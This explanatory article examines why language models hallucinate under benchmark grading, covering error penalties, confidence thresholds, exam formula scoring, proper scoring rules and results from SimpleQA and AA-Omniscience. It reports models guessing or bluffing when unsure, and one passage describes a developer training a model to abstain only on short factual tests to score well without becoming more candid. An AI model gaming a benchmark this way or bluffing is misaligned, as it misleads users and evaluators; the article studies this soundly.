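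A model that knows 60% of the answers to four-option questions gains 10 points on each of nine ordinary tests if it guesses the rest instead of abstaining. On a tenth test that deducts a point for every wrong answer, guessing lowers its score from 60 to 40, but its average over all ten tests still rises by 7 points. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding more tests beside them.

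A separate test can still outweigh the others if it penalizes wrong answers heavily enough. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers in every pass-or-fail part of the Artificial Analysis index, and gets 10% of its guesses right. If it guesses on everything it doesn't know, it gains 2 index points elsewhere but loses 4.6 on AA-Omniscience, mainly because its hallucination rate rises from 0% to 100%, so it scores higher overall by abstaining. If 25% of its guesses are right, guessing instead gives it a net gain of 1 point.

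So 5% of the weight can be enough to reverse the incentive, if it counts toward the score people look at. But a developer could train the model to abstain on short factual questions and keep guessing elsewhere, which would do well on this index without making the model more candid in general.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that measures hallucinations, came out in 2025, but it didn't solve the problem. According to Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on it when OpenAI released the model in April 2026, but gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten when it didn't have the right one. Random guesses rarely succeed on open questions, so a model must know a lot to reach 57%. The site therefore goes too far when it concludes that the top-scoring models are the ones most willing to bluff rather than the most knowledgeable.

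### How much grading explains

Knowing that leaderboards reward guessing is not enough to tell how many errors this incentive causes. All developers face similar leaderboards, yet their models behave very differently. On SimpleQA, o4-mini guessed far more often than GPT-5-mini, although both came from OpenAI, and Gemini 4 Carbon rarely guesses on AA-Omniscience. A pressure shared by all models can't explain these differences. Hallucination rates have also fallen substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, even though binary grading was the norm during that time.

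They answer that leaderboards slow progress but do not prevent it. Methods that reduce hallucinations exist, and more developers would adopt them if doing so didn't lower their models' scores. This explanation fits the falling hallucination rates, but it makes the claim harder to test. Estimating the effect directly would require a company to develop the same model twice, selecting once for accuracy and once for a score that penalizes errors. Nobody has published such a comparison.

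Base models also produce plausible errors before anyone grades them, as stated in the first half of the theory. Santosh Vempala, an OpenAI collaborator at Georgia Tech, says that post-training does reduce hallucinations and could in principle eliminate them, but that current grading gives a model no reason to say "I don't know". He also describes the work behind the preprint as "entirely theoretical". Mohsin and colleagues treat grading as one of four sources of hallucinations, alongside fundamental limits, flawed data and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. This division is reasonable, but they don't measure how much each source contributes either.

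Some errors might persist however models are graded. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* discusses a riddle in which a father dies in a car accident and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy, saying "he is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. In a changed version, the mother dies and the surgeon is the father, but models trained on the original gave answers such as a second mother. A penalty for errors helps only if the model has some internal signal that its answer is doubtful, and the riddle's familiar pattern may leave it without one.

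OpenAI argues that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. Researchers have found signals of uncertainty inside models that support this for many questions. But these findings don't show that every mistake comes with such a signal, so better grading would probably reduce guesses more than confident misunderstandings.

A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge called the paper a "giant cope" that blames the evaluations for a broken technology. The suspicion is understandable because a theory that faults shared benchmarks is convenient for a company whose chatbot makes things up. But OpenAI's own reports use those benchmarks, and the proof of Observation 1 is valid regardless of who publishes it. The complaint is stronger against the inferred links, since the evidence for them comes partly from insiders describing their own industry.

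### Whether users would accept more abstentions

Even with better leaderboards, companies might want models that always answer. *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, a 2025 news story from *Science*, quotes Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield: "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product." According to the story, if a chatbot admitted ignorance too often, its users would look for answers elsewhere. That would hurt a company trying to grow and become profitable.

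In Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, the researcher Velldal partly disagrees with Xing. He says people want clear answers, "but not if they're wrong". He would prefer a model that admits it doesn't know, though he agrees that a model isn't much use if it refuses too often.

Both are predictions about users, and neither comes with data on how many would leave. Xing's concern is most convincing where people can't detect errors, because an invented answer then looks better than none. It is less convincing in professional work, where mistakes have visible consequences. Harvey's involvement in a legal test that gives no credit for hallucinated content suggests that some customers care a lot about accuracy. Users would also see fewer abstentions than benchmarks suggest. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA, but that test is hard by design and the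 model had no web access.

The extra computation needed to check for uncertainty could also favor models that answer without checking. Kalai and colleagues' method generates two answers and then asks the model whether they agree, so it needs three calls to the model instead of one. They chose it for its simplicity and note that other methods are more efficient. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, predicted when a model should abstain by using activity it already produces before it starts to write. The extra computation is therefore a weak argument against abstention itself, though it is a good reason not to check every reply by repetition.

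The Algorithmic Bridge also asks why companies in a competitive market would adopt scoring that takes effort and makes their products look worse. They may not have to agree, because outside organizations run many of the leaderboards. Artificial Analysis, for example, could add a hallucination measure to its index without waiting for developers to ask for one. But companies choose which results to advertise, and can keep quoting accuracy.

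If Xing is right, changing the benchmarks would remove only one reason for models to guess. Companies would still have to decide how many users they are willing to disappoint by letting their models say "I don't know".

### An old idea from exams

Teachers have long known that students guess when a blank answer scores the same as a wrong one. OpenAI lists exams that have deducted points for wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. OpenAI writes in its announcement of the preprint that "This idea is not new", and researchers have studied error penalties for machines since at least 1970.

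Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to build such penalties for wrong answers into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, and to state them in the question. Students usually know how an exam treats wrong answers and can decide when a guess is worth the risk. They also learn outside school that making up a birthday is embarrassing, but developers have to teach a model this through training.

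## Scoring rules under which abstaining pays

Deducting enough points for wrong answers can make "I don't know" the best reply to a question.

### The penalty and the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. *L* is the error penalty. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if this expression is above zero. Rearranging it gives

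*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

This *t* is the confidence threshold. A model maximizes its expected score by answering when its chance of being right is above *t* and abstaining when it is below. Kalai and colleagues use penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A penalty of 0 is binary grading, under which any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A penalty of 1 gives the net score that Artificial Analysis reports for its test of factual recall. In the 2025 preprint, OpenAI lists the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint for 3, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

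A test can create the same incentive without deducting points if it gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then has an expected score of *p*, so it beats abstaining when *p* is above *t*. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version. With a threshold of 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. The conversion doesn't change which choice is best, because it applies equally to every score. Kalai and colleagues prefer giving credit for abstentions because the incentive is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

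*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another scale for the same rule, with 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. The expected score of answering is *p* − *t*.

### A worked example

Imagine a model that faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on 30 and a 20% chance on the other 30, and it knows which questions are which. Its expected scores are:

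| What the model answers | *L* = 0 (*t* = 0) | *L* = 1 (*t* = 0.5) | *L* = 3 (*t* = 0.75) | *L* = 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | **60** | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| The 70 it is at least 60% sure of | 54 | **38** | 6 | −90 |
| The 40 it is 90% sure of | 36 | 32 | **24** | **0** |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

If the model answers everything, it gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong. That gives it the highest score it can get under binary grading, but a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer cuts the score from 60 to 20. If it abstains on the 30 questions on which it is only 20% sure, it loses 6 right answers and avoids 24 wrong ones, which raises the score to 38. With a penalty of 3, answering the questions on which it is 60% sure also lowers the score. With a penalty of 9, answering those on which it is 90% sure leaves the score unchanged, because the 4 wrong answers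 cancel the 36 points from right ones.

Penalizing wrong answers doesn't change the ranking of models that never abstain. If a model answers every question and gets a share *c* right, its average score is *c* − *L*(1 − *c*), or (1 + *L*)*c* − *L*, which rises with accuracy whatever the penalty *L*. The penalty can change the ranking only if some model abstains, and then it favors models that abstain on questions they would otherwise get wrong.

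### Chow's rule

Engineers faced the same choice long before language models existed. A pattern recognition program that sorts inputs into classes, such as scanned characters into letters, can reject an unclear input instead of classifying it. C. K. Chow derived the best policy for such programs in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). His better-known paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), analyzes how the error rate and rejection rate depend on each other.

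Under Chow's rule, if an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a smaller penalty λ, the program should reject an input when its chance of error, 1 − *p*, is greater than λ. This is the same as abstaining when *p* is below *t* = 1 − λ. A test that gives 75% credit for "I don't know" applies Chow's rule with a rejection penalty of 0.25.

The rule is optimal only if the program's probability estimates are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in these estimates can make a single threshold worse than separate thresholds for each class. In the worked example, if the model wrongly put its chance of being right on the middle group at 90%, it would answer 70 questions at a penalty of 3 and score 6 instead of 24.

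### Formula scoring in exams

Exam designers introduced error penalties for a different reason, to cancel the points that students win by luck. In *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (1988), Robert Frary of Virginia Polytechnic Institute explains that the method originally assumed that students either know an answer or guess blindly. On four-option questions, a blind guesser gets about one question right for every three wrong, so deducting a third of a point per error removes the expected gain. In general, if a student gets *R* questions right and *W* wrong on a test with *C* options per question, the formula is

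score = *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1)

For a question with *C* options, an error penalty of 1/(*C* − 1) puts the confidence threshold for answering at 1/*C*, the success rate of a blind guess. The old SAT, a U.S. college admission test, had five options per question and deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, so its threshold was 0.2. A student who guessed blindly on every question would have scored about zero.

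Students with any partial knowledge still gain by guessing. Frary describes a student who doesn't know the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option on each. Guessing among the other three should yield 5 right answers and 10 wrong, for a gain of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points. Early exam instructions nevertheless told students not to guess when unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who ignored this advice would probably outscore equally able ones who followed it. *To Guess or Not to Guess* shows that under formula scoring, a student who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering than by skipping.

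The formula would have almost no effect on open questions. For a birthday, with 365 possible answers, it would deduct 1/364 of a point per error. A blind guess would gain nothing on average, but a model that had narrowed the date to one month would still gain by picking a day. A test meant to discourage plausible errors needs a penalty based on the harm errors do rather than on the odds of a lucky guess.

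Even so, a small deduction can greatly change how models with very different error rates compare. In the SimpleQA comparison by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors. With the SAT's quarter-point deduction, o4-mini would score 1.4 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini 10.8. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

### Students who skip too much

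The threshold calculation assumes that a test-taker cares only about the expected score. People who dislike risk may skip questions even when guessing would raise their expected score. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* tested this with practice questions from SAT II history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes toward risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge.

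Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020) found that the change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gender gaps in scores, mainly among high-performing students and in math, social science and chemistry. But *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, which reports a field experiment with more than 500 students at a Spanish university, found that penalties did not harm women. Women did better than men on both parts of the exam, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties.

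Researchers also disagree about whether the penalties are worth their drawbacks. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, modeled how students answered Turkey's university entrance exam. Women and high-ability students were more averse to risk, but this had little effect on their scores. According to *Precision versus bias*, a VoxEU article on this research, that is because students with different attitudes to risk started guessing at almost the same point, at about a 26% or 27% chance of being right, so few questions fell between the two thresholds. The penalty also made the exam more precise. Raising it from 0.25 points to 1 had an effect similar to lengthening the exam from 45 questions to 70.

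Simulations in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* also favor a fairly high penalty, because the measurement error it prevents outweighs the bias against cautious students. But in Budescu and Bo's model (*Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, 2015), any penalty hurts both test-takers and test-makers, and does the most harm to people who are averse to risk and losses. Their model takes its loss aversion from psychological theory, while Akyol and colleagues estimated attitudes to risk from students' exam data. The exam data are better evidence about how people behave when a university place depends on the result.

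*On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that deducting points for errors and awarding points for abstentions give the same incentives only to people who are neutral toward risk. Its field experiment suggests that risk aversion explains why students respond to the two rules differently. The choice may matter less for language models. A small comparison of the two wordings by Kalai and colleagues suggested similar performance.

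The College Board dropped the deduction for wrong answers from the redesigned SAT, which students first took in March 2016. *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) explains that students should give their best answer to every question without fear of losing points. The College Board also wanted to help students use their time efficiently and to remove test-taking strategies unrelated to what the test measures. It also cut the number of options from five to four. With both changes, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average instead of nothing.

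These are good reasons for an exam meant to measure reading and math. Whether a nervous 17-year-old skips a question is weak evidence of how well they can read. A chatbot test, however, should also measure the decision to answer or abstain, because users depend on that decision whenever they ask a question the model can't answer.

### Scoring stated confidence

A test can ask the model for an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right, instead of setting a threshold. Users can then decide how much confidence they require. This works only if the model gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability *p*. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules.

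Some scoring rules that look reasonable reward a model for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose a test counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and deducts the difference between that number and the model's stated confidence. A model that is 60% sure and says so loses 0.4 if it is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, or 0.48 on average. If it claims to be 100% sure, it loses only 0.4 on average.

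The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, squares the distance. The expected loss is then

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model's report *q* affects only the term (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Overstating or understating its confidence therefore increases the model's average loss. The model that is 60% sure now loses 0.24 on average if it reports 60%, and 0.40 if it reports 100%.

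The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and it changes with *q* at the rate

(*p* − *q*)/(*q*(1 − *q*))

This rate is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above *p*, so the score again peaks at *q* = *p*. The two rules differ most when a model claims to be 100% sure and is wrong. It then loses 1 point under the Brier score but infinitely many under the logarithmic rule.

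A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its true confidence in an answer, but it doesn't necessarily encourage a good answer. If the model reports its true probability *p* of being right, its expected Brier loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving absurd answers and reporting 0% confidence in them. Training can lead to this outcome. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), rewarding only the Brier or logarithmic score pushed a model's accuracy from 31% to below 1%.

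Giving a point for correctness and subtracting the Brier loss solves this problem. Honest reporting is still optimal, because the extra point doesn't depend on *q*. With an honest report, the expected score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected score.

This combined score is also closely related to the error penalty. Suppose a user answers on the model's behalf, passing on its answer at every threshold below *q* and abstaining at every threshold above. On the scale with 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

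- *q* − *q*²/2 if the answer is right
- −*q*²/2 if the answer is wrong

Both equal exactly half of the combined score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows more generally that the average is a strictly proper scoring rule for any weighting of the thresholds that leaves none out. Asking for a confidence level is therefore like testing the model at every threshold at once.

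Kalai and colleagues point out that withholding a very doubtful answer may be better than giving it with a stated probability, especially for users who ignore such warnings. Constant percentages would also sound odd in conversation, as in OpenAI's example of a chatbot that says it is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

### Open and closed rubrics

Most earlier research applied error penalties during grading without telling the model about them, which Kalai and colleagues call a closed rubric. An open rubric includes the scoring of errors and abstentions in the question. For a penalty of 1, the question might state that a correct answer gets 1 point and an incorrect one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For binary grading, it would state that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess. Although most earlier penalties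 were hidden, OpenAI credits Wu and colleagues with prompts that state them.

When the penalty is hidden, a model has to use one policy without knowing which one scores best. In the worked example, answering 70 questions is best at a penalty of 1, but answering only 40 is best at a penalty of 3. A developer who doesn't know the penalty can't train a model that gets the top score on both tests, unless the model is always right. If the penalty is in the prompt, the same model can answer 70 questions on one test and 40 on the other.

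Stating the penalty allows one model to be best at every threshold but doesn't guarantee it. A second model with a 65% chance of being right on each of the 100 questions would score 65 on average under binary grading, beating the first model's 60. At a penalty of 1 it would average 30, below the first model's 38, and at a penalty of 3 it could do no better than abstain on everything. The second model does worse under these penalties because it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

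OpenAI argues that developers would struggle to agree on hidden thresholds because the harm an error does depends on the setting. If the question states the threshold, the grading is objective even when the number is arbitrary or random. Anyone can add a sentence stating the threshold to an existing benchmark, including one that tests programming.

These tests measure what OpenAI calls behavioral calibration, which means that the model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. (The preprint's definition mistakenly reverses the comparison.) The model doesn't have to express its confidence as a number. Researchers can check its calibration by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. If a model answers some questions at a threshold of 0.75 but declines them at 0.9, it should get between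 75% and 90% of them right.

Models don't necessarily follow the threshold they are given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

### Where the rules break down

The right confidence threshold depends on the use. Suppose a correct case citation saves a lawyer one hour of research and a made-up one takes ten hours to put right. The penalty should be 10, and the model should answer only if it is more than 91% sure. For someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz, a wrong suggestion might do a tenth as much harm as a right one does good, which puts the threshold at about 9%. A benchmark with one fixed penalty favors the model that suits one of these users over the model that suits the other.

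When nobody can say how heavily to penalize an abstention, a rule can set a limit instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a rule that sets a maximum error rate for the answers a program gives and has it answer as many questions as possible within that limit. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* covers a rule that limits how often the program may abstain, which makes sense if people have to handle the cases it declines and can take on only so many. Someone still has to choose the limit under either rule, but that may be easier than choosing a penalty for abstaining.

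The rules also assume that every reply is correct, wrong or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues call this scheme "deliberately simple", and OpenAI's preprint calls it a "false trichotomy". If someone asks for Adam Kalai's birthday, "sometime in autumn" is true and somewhat useful, but it fits none of the three. An answer that begins with "I would guess" doesn't fit either, nor does a question asking what the user means. The rules also penalize an error of one day as much as an error of ten years.

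Long replies fit even less well. If a model writes a biography with 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. If a single false claim makes the whole biography wrong, a model facing a penalty of 1 should refuse to write it, although on average 19 of the 20 claims would be true. For such cases, OpenAI suggests measuring degrees of hallucination by the number of errors in a reply. A model could then leave out a doubtful date and still write the rest.

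Grading mistakes weaken the penalty. If the grader accepts a share *b* of wrong answers as correct, a guess pays whenever

*p* > (*t* − *b*)/(1 − *b*)

With a confidence threshold of 0.5 and a grader that accepts one wrong answer in five, the actual threshold falls to 0.375. If the grader accepts more than half of wrong answers, guessing always scores better on average than abstaining. Faulty reference answers raise the actual threshold, especially when the penalty for wrong answers is high. Wei and colleagues estimated that roughly 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 97 out of 100 under binary grading, but only 70 with a penalty of 9 points per answer marked wrong.

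High thresholds can also make a useless model look good. At a penalty of 9, the model in the worked example scores no higher by answering its 40 safest questions than by answering none. If the test instead gives credit for abstentions, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything gets 90 points out of 100. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 89 right, which most people would find far more useful, gets 89. Testing at several penalties, including zero (binary grading), reveals the problem because a model that always abstains scores nothing when the penalty is zero.

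Finally, people who use chatbots rarely state a threshold, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes closed rubrics closer to real use. A model could follow every stated threshold and still make up a birthday when a user asks for one without stating a threshold. The model then has to judge from the question how much an error would matter, which most open-rubric tests don't require. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed-rubric tests could measure this judgment if their hidden penalties fit the context of each question, but the test designers would first have to estimate how much harm each error does.

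## What happens when tests penalise wrong answers

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a change in scoring would favor a more cautious version of the same model. They put all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and scored each model with and without a simple check for doubtful answers.

### Checking whether two answers agree

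Each model answered every question twice, independently. It then received the question and both answers, and judged whether the answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer counted as its reply; otherwise, the reply counted as an abstention. The check is meant to catch guesses, since a model guessing a birthday tends to name a different date each time but repeats a date it has learned. The score without the check is the average over the same two answers, so a lucky sample helps both scores alike.

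In the first round, the models saw only the question (a closed rubric). Kalai and colleagues report the accuracy of these replies and their score with a penalty of 1 point per error. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, and whatever remains is abstention. GPT-5 scored 0.49 and 0.05, which means it got 44% of the questions wrong and abstained on 7%. The same subtraction gives the shares for all four models, to within a point or so of rounding:

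| Closed rubric | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 61% | 9% | 30% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 with check | 42% | 14% | 44% | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 |
| Grok 4 with check | 36% | 15% | 49% | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 34% | 20% | 46% | 0.14 |

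The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy by 7 percentage points. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the check raises its score from 0.05 to 0.28. GPT-5 lost about 7 right answers for every 30 errors it avoided, so the check raises its score at any penalty above 7/30, or roughly a quarter of a point. Gemini 3 Pro lost the most right answers per error avoided, and the check raises its score only if the penalty is above about half a point.

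The check can't catch an error that the model repeats in both answers. With the check, GPT-5 was still wrong on 14% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on 20%. The check removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's errors, compared with two thirds for each of the other models. It probably removed fewer because Claude Opus 4.5 already abstained on a third of the questions by default, presumably including many on which its two answers would have differed.

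### Telling the models about the penalty

In the second round, the researchers used an open rubric. They added a sentence to each question that stated how much credit an abstention would earn, then converted the results to the equivalent error penalties. For a penalty of zero, they told the models to make their best guess. The scores were:

| Open rubric | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0 with check | Penalty 1 | Penalty 1 with check |
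|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When the penalty was 1, stating it in the prompt raised every model's score, even without the check. Grok 4 improved the most, from 0.02 to 0.22. The models therefore had some information about which of their answers were doubtful, and used more of it when the prompt stated the penalty. But for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, running the check without stating the penalty helped more than stating the penalty without the check. All four models scored highest when the prompt stated the penalty and the check was run.

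The check now also raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points, but it worked differently at a penalty of zero. In that case the prompt told the models never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gain comes from having two answers to choose from, not from abstaining. A developer can still adopt a procedure that abstains when the rules reward it and guesses when they don't, without losing accuracy. But the closed-rubric results show that a penalty alone was enough to make the check worthwhile, so stating the rule mainly removes the conflict between the penalized score and accuracy.

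The open rubric also gives a fairer measure of what cautious models know. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right when it saw only the question and 46% when told to guess, which nearly closed its gap with GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5-mini rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2% when told to guess.

In that comparison, telling GPT-5-mini to guess cut its abstentions from 63.2% of the questions to 1.5%. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other replies stayed about the same, only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so the model had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

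Among the four larger models, the order depends on both the penalty and whether the prompt states it. Gemini 3 Pro always comes first. Claude Opus 4.5 is last on closed-rubric accuracy, rises to second when the same replies lose a point per error, and falls back to last when the prompt states the penalty. A hidden penalty favours a model that is already cautious, but stating it lets the other models be cautious too, and their higher accuracy puts them all ahead of Claude again. The gaps are small, and the researchers warn that they used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the experiment is a poor guide to which company's model is best.

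### Penalties of 3 and 9

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although the prompt had made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right.

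SimpleQA's faulty reference answers explain a little of the models' negative scores, since they could lower even a perfect model's score by about 12 points out of 100 at a penalty of 3. Unless the models scored only just below zero, most of the shortfall at that penalty would still have to come from their overconfidence. Models can also be too cautious, as GPT-4o was when it abstained too often at a low stated confidence threshold.

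The check also improved the open-rubric scores at these penalties. Rescoring the closed-rubric replies with the shares above gives a clearer measure of how much the check can help. At a penalty of 3, the replies without the check score about −0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro and between −0.5 and −0.9 for the other three models. The check raises Gemini 3 Pro to about 0.34 and GPT-5 to about zero, but the other two stay below zero. At a penalty of 9, all four stay below zero even with the check, because none of them is right nine times out of ten when its two answers agree.

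Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylized. It covers one test of short factual questions and one way to reduce errors, which they chose for its simplicity. It is also unclear whether one of the models was GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. The *Nature* paper lists GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the experiment's code, lists GPT-5.2. Both give the same total cost of $2,778.56, so they seem to describe the same run.

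The researchers also did not train any models. They showed which version of an existing model would rank higher under each score, but they did not test how a developer would respond to the score or how a model trained on it would behave.

### AA-Omniscience

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis has run *AA-Omniscience*, a test that penalises wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or dropped ambiguous ones. For example, it added the court and the year to a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Like the writers of SimpleQA, Artificial Analysis selected difficult questions by trying them on models from many companies.

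The models answer without web access or other tools. The prompt instructs them to be clear when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer." This places the test between an open and a closed rubric. The prompt indicates that an error is worse than an abstention but not by how much, so the models can't work out the threshold.

In *AA-Omniscience*, a grading model sorts replies into four groups: correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader marks "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply saying that the tested model isn't certain as not attempted. When asked who invented a thought experiment, a model that says it doesn't know but names two possible people is also marked as not attempting the question. SimpleQA's graders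 would mark a similar reply wrong, so *AA-Omniscience* is more lenient towards honest hedging.

If *p* is the share of partially correct answers, the main score, now called the net score, is

100 · (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, which builds on a suggestion by Wei and colleagues to deduct points for errors on SimpleQA. Partial answers and abstentions both earn 0. A model that always abstained would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested in November 2025, because only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above 0. Despite the prompt, all but one of the models attempted at least 65% of the questions.

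Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes the same kind of score, also called a net score. Kalai and colleagues don't think the net score's 50% threshold suits every use, but they consider the score arguably better than accuracy.

### Reading the hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* also reports a hallucination rate, *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which is the share of wrong answers among the replies that are not fully correct. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% in April 2026. The second figure is the source of the "nearly nine times out of ten" in Live in the Future. It applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (86% of 43%), not 86%. About 61% of the answers it gave were right.

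The table shows the hallucination rate and the share of all questions answered incorrectly for several leading models. Where Artificial Analysis and press reports give only some of the figures, the rest are calculated from the formulas.

| Model and date of results | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, late 2025 | 36% | 49% | 31% | 5 |
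| Grok 4, late 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high), late 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | 53% | 88% | 41% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | About 57% | 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, December 2026 | At most 66% | 4% | At most 4% | At most 64 |

The last two rows come from version 1.1 of the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which left 3,000 and lowered most models' net scores. Accuracy therefore can't be compared between versions. The hallucination rate should be less affected, because models had answered most of the removed questions correctly and the rate excludes correct answers.

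Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average net score on the published questions was 0.2 points lower than on the private ones. If developers had trained their models on the published questions, those scores should have been higher, so memorized answers probably don't explain the results.

### Do the best models still guess?

By the end of 2026, models from different developers behaved differently on tests that penalise wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 still guessed often, and abstained or answered partially on only about 9% of all questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they didn't get right. Artificial Analysis' summary omits Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy, but three versions of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top places with net scores of 64 to 67, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net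 score can't exceed 64. Its accuracy is therefore at most about 66%, which means it abstained or answered partially on at least a third of the questions.

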